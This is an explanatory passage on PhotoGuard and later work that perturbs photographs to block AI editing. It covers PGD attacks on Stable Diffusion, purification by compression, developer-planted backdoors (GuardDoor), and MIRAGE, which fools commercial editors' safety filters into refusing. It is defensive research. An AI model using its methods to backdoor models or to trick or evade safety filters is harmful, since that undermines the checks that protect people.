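The search uses PGD. In each of 200 rounds, it measures the squared distance between the photograph's current code and the grey code, moves each pixel value by 2/255 in whichever direction reduces that distance, and cuts any total change above 16/255 back to that limit. A pixel value can reach the limit after eight rounds, so most of the rounds refine the pattern. The finished picture should look like the original to a person, but its code is close to that of a grey square. The model then has little of the real scene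 to work from, so its edit comes out unrealistic or unrelated to the photograph.

The team chose a limit of 16/255 as large enough to disrupt the model and small enough to escape notice, but reported no test with viewers. This limit is large by the standards of Salman's earlier work. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, changing every value by the full 16/255 would give a perturbation with an l2 length of about 24, while the certified defences of 2019 to 2022 gave guarantees for lengths of about 0.5 to 3.

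This attack takes little compute because it runs only the encoder. It does not use a prompt, so the owner does not have to guess what edit someone will attempt. But the editor's prompt still reaches the denoising network intact. When the team edited the immunized tennis photograph, the model still produced two men in wedding suits, with visual artefacts that showed the picture had been manipulated.

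### The diffusion attack

To weaken the prompt as well, the team aimed a second attack at the model's final output. Let f be the whole editing process, from encoder to decoder, and let x_target be the picture the owner wants it to produce, such as a grey square or random noise:

δ = arg min ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

This attack uses the same budget, step size and number of rounds as the encoder attack, but the prompt now affects the quantity that PGD minimizes. If the prompt moves the output towards a wedding, the output is far from grey, and PGD adjusts the perturbation to counteract the prompt's effect. In the team's example, the edited picture contained no wedding suits.

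But the owner cannot know which prompt a stranger will type, and the paper's pseudocode does not specify which prompt f should use while the perturbation is computed. The attack's practical value depends on how well a perturbation computed with one prompt works against other prompts.

The diffusion attack is also much harder to run. PGD uses information about how each pixel of the photograph affects the final picture, which backpropagation computes by working backwards through every operation in between. This requires keeping intermediate results from each operation in memory. One edit runs the denoising network up to 100 times, and the stored results from all those runs did not fit on the largest GPU the team used, an A100 with 40 GB of memory. They therefore backpropagated through only a few denoising steps. This gives an approximate gradient, but they found that the resulting perturbations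 still worked. Even so, each of the 200 rounds requires a run of the diffusion process, while the encoder attack needs only one pass through the encoder per round.

### The original evaluation

Salman and colleagues tested both attacks on one model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, and first inspected the results by eye. Given a photograph of a white cow on a beach and a prompt for a black cow, the model produced a realistic black cow from the original photograph but not after the encoder attack. In masked edits such as the wedding, both attacks prevented a realistic result, and the diffusion attack spoiled the picture more.

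They then made 60 edits using various images and prompts, and compared the edits of immunized photographs with edits of the unprotected originals. FID measures the distance between two sets of images using features extracted by a pretrained network, so a higher value means the sets differ more. SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. As a baseline, the team also added random noise of the same strength as the perturbations.

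| Added to the photograph | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.57 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

Both attacks changed the edits more than random noise did, and the diffusion attack changed them most. The order is the same on all nine of the other similarity measures in the paper. This agreement makes the ranking more trustworthy than the FID values themselves, which are unreliable because they were estimated from 60 images, and researchers usually use thousands.

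The baseline, random noise of the same strength, lowered SSIM from 1 to 0.75 even though the model still made good edits. Harmless noise would therefore cause about half of the drop to 0.50 seen with the diffusion attack.

These scores show that immunization changes the edit, but they do not measure whether the edit looks fake. If the perturbation led the model to put the two men in a different but equally convincing church, SSIM would fall, but the forger would still have a usable picture. The team judged their own examples unrealistic, but they did not ask other people to tell the edits from real photographs, which would have tested the paper's central claim more directly.

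The team also used CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space, to score how well each edit matched its prompt. The diffusion attack lowered the match, as intended. This shows that the editing model followed the prompt less closely, but not that the prompt had lost all influence. The team compared only edits of the original, noisy and immunized photographs, and gave no score for unrelated pictures and prompts.

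The edit also depends on the random seed, a number that fixes the noise the model uses. For each photograph, the team searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit, then used the same seed on the immunized version. This is a sensible control, because any difference between the two edits must then come from the perturbation.

The test is also easier to pass than a real forger's attack would be. The team picked each seed because it worked well on the unprotected photograph, so almost any disturbance was likely to make the result worse. A forger would have only the immunized copy, but could try dozens of seeds and prompts and keep the best result. The evaluation does not show how often such a search would succeed. If it usually took many attempts, PhotoGuard would still have achieved its stated aim of making malicious edits harder.

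The paper reports no test on any other model, but VentureBeat described PhotoGuard as "designed to combat advanced gen AI models like DALL-E and Midjourney", and Cristantiello (2023) made much the same claim on Boston.com in *MIT researchers create new tool to fight AI image manipulation*. The confusion may have started with MIT's article, which opens by naming those two systems as examples of how easy image manipulation had become. MIT EECS did not say the team had tested PhotoGuard on either.

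Both attacks need white-box access to the model. Stable Diffusion's weights were public, but those of DALL-E and Midjourney were not, so the team could not have optimized a perturbation directly against either system and could only have hoped that one made for Stable Diffusion would transfer. Salman was more cautious than the headline writers, telling VentureBeat that the paper was a proof of concept and that a fully effective tool would need versions tailored to specific models. VentureBeat also reported that the team advised against using PhotoGuard to protect real photographs at that stage.

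## PhotoGuard's limits, its policy proposal and later tests, 2023 to 2026

Salman and colleagues named two limits of immunization in the 2023 paper. First, cropping, rotating, filtering or denoising a photograph may undo the perturbation. Second, a perturbation made for current diffusion models may have no effect on later ones. The team expected known techniques to solve the first problem, and wanted policy to "encourage—or compel" the companies that build the models to help with the second.

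### Compression, noise removal and visibility

Purification can be accidental, since many websites compress or resize every uploaded picture. The team's answer was to draw on earlier research into robust perturbations. One common technique optimizes the perturbation over many randomly transformed copies of the image, so that it works on average across them. EditShield, a later protection method, uses this technique.

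In *GuardDoor*, Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025) tested EditShield and PhotoGuard's encoder attack on 400 celebrity photographs and paintings. They gave both methods a perturbation budget of 16/255 and used a version of EditShield optimized to survive smoothing. Stable Diffusion 2.1 edited the pictures, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared edits of protected and unprotected pictures and rated the protection from 0 to 10.

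| Processing before the edit | PhotoGuard, encoder attack | EditShield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Added noise | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| AI upscaling | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| JPEG compression | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Cleaning with a diffusion model | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| IMPRESS, a purpose-built purifier | 4.1 | 5.5 |

JPEG compression weakened PhotoGuard's protection by 1.1 points, nearly as much as IMPRESS, the purpose-built purifier. EditShield held up well against IMPRESS, but JPEG weakened it by 1.6 points, so optimizing for one kind of processing did not protect it against another. It is harder to say how much protection remained, because the table has no scores for unprotected pictures that went through the same processing, which would show what complete failure looks like. The FID between edits of PhotoGuard-protected pictures and edits of unprotected ones fell from 36.7 to about 22 after either JPEG or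 IMPRESS, so the edits became much more alike.

Research on tools that protect artists suggests a similar weakness. Tools such as Glaze and Mist perturb artworks so that a model fine-tuned on them fails to learn the artist's style. PhotoGuard addresses a different threat, the editing of a single photograph, but its perturbations are of the same kind and can be subjected to the same processing. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr among the work showing that simple steps such as compression and added noise can defeat the artists' tools.

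JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A small pixel change can disappear in the rounding. *DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the perturbation into the rounded values, changing them by up to one rounding step. The owner chooses a JPEG quality in advance, and compression at any higher quality should leave the perturbation largely intact.

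The DCT-Shield paper compared the methods on 150 pictures using InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions. On average, human raters scored DCT-Shield slightly higher than PhotoGuard for protection (4.35 against 4.16) and for hiding the perturbation (4.22 against 3.96), but automatic measures of visibility gave conflicting results about which method was better. DCT-Shield had a clearer advantage under JPEG compression, keeping more of its effect than the older methods at qualities from 65% to 95%. Compression harsher than the owner planned for can still weaken the protection, and the owner still needs access to an encoder like the one in the forger's editor.

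These experiments show that processing often weakens immunization, but they do not prove that it must. Salman's earlier certificates for classifiers might seem to supply such a proof, but they cover much smaller changes. A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 values, and changing every one by 16/255 gives an l2 length of

(16/255) × √786,432 ≈ 0.0627 × 887 ≈ 56

The certified radii were about 0.5 to 3.5. A perturbation of length 3.5, spread evenly over the same picture, would change each value by about one brightness step, while PhotoGuard may change each value by up to 16 steps. The certificates also apply to a classifier's label, not to the picture an editor produces.

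### Other masks and other editors

In a masked edit such as the wedding picture, the model receives only the part of the perturbation inside the area the forger keeps, so the owner has to guess what that area will be. In *DiffusionGuard*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how much a wrong guess matters, using 42 pictures, each with five masks and ten prompts. They optimized the protection for only one of the masks. Their main score measures how closely the change in the picture matches the change requested in the prompt, so a lower score means better protection.

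| Protection | Expected mask | Four other masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 24.3 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.2 | 23.3 |
| DiffusionGuard | 19.0 | 21.8 |

PhotoGuard lost about 70% of its effect when the mask changed. DiffusionGuard addresses this by randomly shrinking the mask during optimization, so that the perturbation has to work for many outlines. Ordinary diffusion models start with rough shapes, but models built for masked editing produce recognizable facial details in the first denoising step, apparently because they learned in training to copy the kept area. DiffusionGuard therefore attacks only that step, pushing the network to predict as much noise as possible.

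Because it attacks only one step, DiffusionGuard is also faster, reaching in 11 seconds roughly the effect that PhotoGuard reached in 90. With a perturbation budget of 6/255, it did about as well as PhotoGuard with 16/255. But it too lost more than half its effect on unexpected masks.

Choi and colleagues also tested perturbations made for one Stable Diffusion inpainting model on its successor, which the developers had trained from scratch. In the examples they show, the successor could edit images protected by PhotoGuard but not those protected by DiffusionGuard. PhotoGuard therefore met the second limit that Salman's team had named as soon as the next model generation.

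Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) directly target transferability in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*. Their method, TDAE, can be added to existing attacks and has two parts. The first favours perturbations whose effect barely changes when they are altered slightly, since these tend to transfer better. The second repeatedly searches for a small change to the prompt's numerical representation that makes the edit work again, then updates the perturbation to block that edit too, which should also help against unexpected prompts.

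They tested TDAE on 100 pictures, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to compare edits of protected and unprotected pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3, PhotoGuard's diffusion attack scored 0.392 when made for that model but 0.332 when made for the much older version 1.4. TDAE raised the second figure to 0.348, recovering about a quarter of the loss. On InstructPix2Pix, TDAE raised the score of a perturbation made for version 1.4 from 0.304 to 0.354, above the 0.316 that the plain diffusion attack scored when made for InstructPix2Pix itself. Like PhotoGuard's original scores, these scores don't measure how many edits a forger could still use.

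The same tests did not always support the 2023 finding that the diffusion attack is stronger than the encoder attack. On InstructPix2Pix, the encoder attack scored 0.380, well above the diffusion attack's 0.316. Bala and colleagues also found that attacking the whole diffusion process added little to attacking the encoder. The encoder attack, which needs less computation, may therefore be the better choice for some editing models.

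Researchers have continued to adapt immunization to new kinds of model. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, cites defences for diffusion transformers and for models that turn a photograph into a video.

### Future models and the backdoor proposal

A perturbation that defeats every current editor may still fail against later ones. Once a photograph is online, strangers can save it, and the owner cannot update the saved copies. A forger can wait for just one model on which the perturbation fails. Salman and colleagues took this point from a 2021 paper by Evani Radiya-Dixit and co-authors on facial recognition. Some people had perturbed their photographs to try to stop recognition systems from learning from them, but anyone who stored the pictures could often defeat the protection by waiting for a model that it did not fool.

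The PhotoGuard team's solution was to involve the developers. It would work as follows:

1. A developer offers an API, a service that other software can call, through which people and websites immunize photographs against its current editor.
2. When the developer trains its next editor, it plants the old perturbations as backdoors, meaning that it trains the new model to fail whenever it meets one.
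3. A photograph immunized for the old editor then stays protected against the new one. The team called this property forward compatibility.

Under PhotoGuard's policy proposal, the company that trains the models would also perturb the photographs, so it would have no reason to train its next model to ignore the perturbation. In facial recognition, by contrast, the people who perturb photographs and the companies that train the models are opponents. The team did not test the proposal.

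In 2023, Salman told MIT EECS that policymakers should consider rules that "mandate companies to protect user data from such manipulations". He suggested that developers' APIs could add the perturbations automatically, and said that companies needed to invest in making immunization robust. In the same article, Florian Tramèr, a coauthor of the 2022 work on diffusion denoising, agreed that developers had strong incentives to offer such protection and that the law might one day require it. But he called it "a hard open problem" to make protection withstand motivated adversaries, who might soon have better models.

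The incentives look weaker than Tramèr suggested. The developer would pay for the service and for training the backdoor into each new model, while much of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers. Users whose edits failed could switch to a competitor that had not joined. Each developer might also need its own perturbation, and all of them would have to fit invisibly into one photograph. A shared trigger would avoid that but give attackers a single pattern to study. Industry-wide cooperation seems unlikely without a legal requirement.

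GuardDoor is the closest experiment to the proposal. Zeng and colleagues passed each photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs a picture. This process leaves faint traces that differ from picture to picture. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder to treat any picture with such traces as a black square, while encoding other pictures normally. Protecting a photograph took 0.03 seconds, compared with about 12 for PhotoGuard.

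On the scale in the table of processing tests, GuardDoor scored almost 10 with no processing and 7.2 after IMPRESS, its worst result. On faces from a dataset it had not trained on, its worst result was 6.3. A trigger planted by the developer can therefore survive processing much better than a perturbation added by the owner alone. The backdoor might also stop people from editing their own Stable Diffusion images, because those images come out of a similar autoencoder.

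The experiment covers one model at one point in time. It does not show whether the backdoor would survive further fine-tuning, or whether a developer could carry it into a successor with a different architecture. This is especially uncertain for openly released models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. Zeng and colleagues needed only 3,600 training pictures to plant the backdoor, and removing it might take similarly little training.

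Models that are already public pose another problem, because developers cannot add a backdoor to the copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 that people have saved. Salman and colleagues pointed out that image owners can still make perturbations against released models, but a single photograph would then have to resist all of those models at once. Old models matter less as newer ones produce more convincing fakes, and limiting forgers to inferior tools would still serve the team's aim of making forgery harder. The proposal is best suited to closed commercial services, where the developer controls every copy of the model and can retire old versions.

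### Commercial editors and MIRAGE

PhotoGuard on its own also does worst on commercial services. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 148 pictures on editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They computed the older methods' perturbations on FLUX.2 klein, an open editor, then sent the protected pictures to the three services. The table gives the share of pictures for which the edit failed.

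| Method | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

For the older methods, an AI judge decided whether edits had failed, while for MIRAGE the team counted outright refusals. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because editors sometimes fail on ordinary photographs too, and the judge may have counted some of those failures as successes for the older methods. PhotoGuard's perturbations did degrade edits on FLUX.2 klein, so the problem was that they did not transfer well to other models.

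MIRAGE targets the filters that commercial editors use to check uploaded pictures for prohibited content, rather than the image generator. It perturbs an innocent photograph so that the filter classifies it as sexually explicit and the editor refuses to edit it, whatever the prompt. The team had no access to the companies' filters, so they optimized the perturbation against eight open models that represent or moderate images, expecting that a picture that misled all eight would often mislead an unknown filter too.

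The protection needs large perturbations. On a set of 48 photographs, refusal rates were 100% on all three services at a perturbation limit of 16/255, between 75% and 90% at 8/255, and between 17% and 50% at 4/255. The team acknowledges that the larger perturbations leave visible artefacts. Protecting one 1024 by 1024 picture took 15 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

Compression, blurring, shrinking and simulated screenshots did not undo any refusals, but a social-media crop lowered the refusal rates to between 73% and 77%. Cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model reduced them to between 56% and 78%, and an attacker who knew the method and optimized against it reduced them to between 6% and 11%. A forger can also avoid the filter by using an open editor on their own computer. In a few examples, Nasery and colleagues combined MIRAGE with a PhotoGuard-style perturbation and obtained both refusals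 from the services and degraded edits from a known open model.

MIRAGE also depends on companies not correcting a mistake in their filters. Nasery and colleagues argue that companies tolerate false alarms because failing to block harmful content is worse for them. But the success rate against Grok fluctuated noticeably within June 2026, and the team inferred that providers may update their systems without notice. If these filters classify a photograph as explicit, a social network's moderation system might do the same when the owner tries to post it.

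### Laws and provenance by late 2026

Governments have mostly regulated what happens after someone makes a fake. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's AI Act includes duties to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images and to disclose deepfakes, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Companies have focused on provenance tools that help viewers check where a picture came from, such as Apple's Reference Image and the Content Credentials standard, which attaches a signed history to a file.

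These measures help victims get fakes removed and help viewers recognize them, but they do not stop an editing tool from altering a photograph. None of the laws requires developers to offer immunization, and no major developer appears to provide the service Salman's team proposed. Regulators have also begun to act against the editing tools. In June 2026, Canada's privacy watchdog found that Grok's image generator had violated the country's privacy law, according to a Reuters report that Nasery and colleagues cite.
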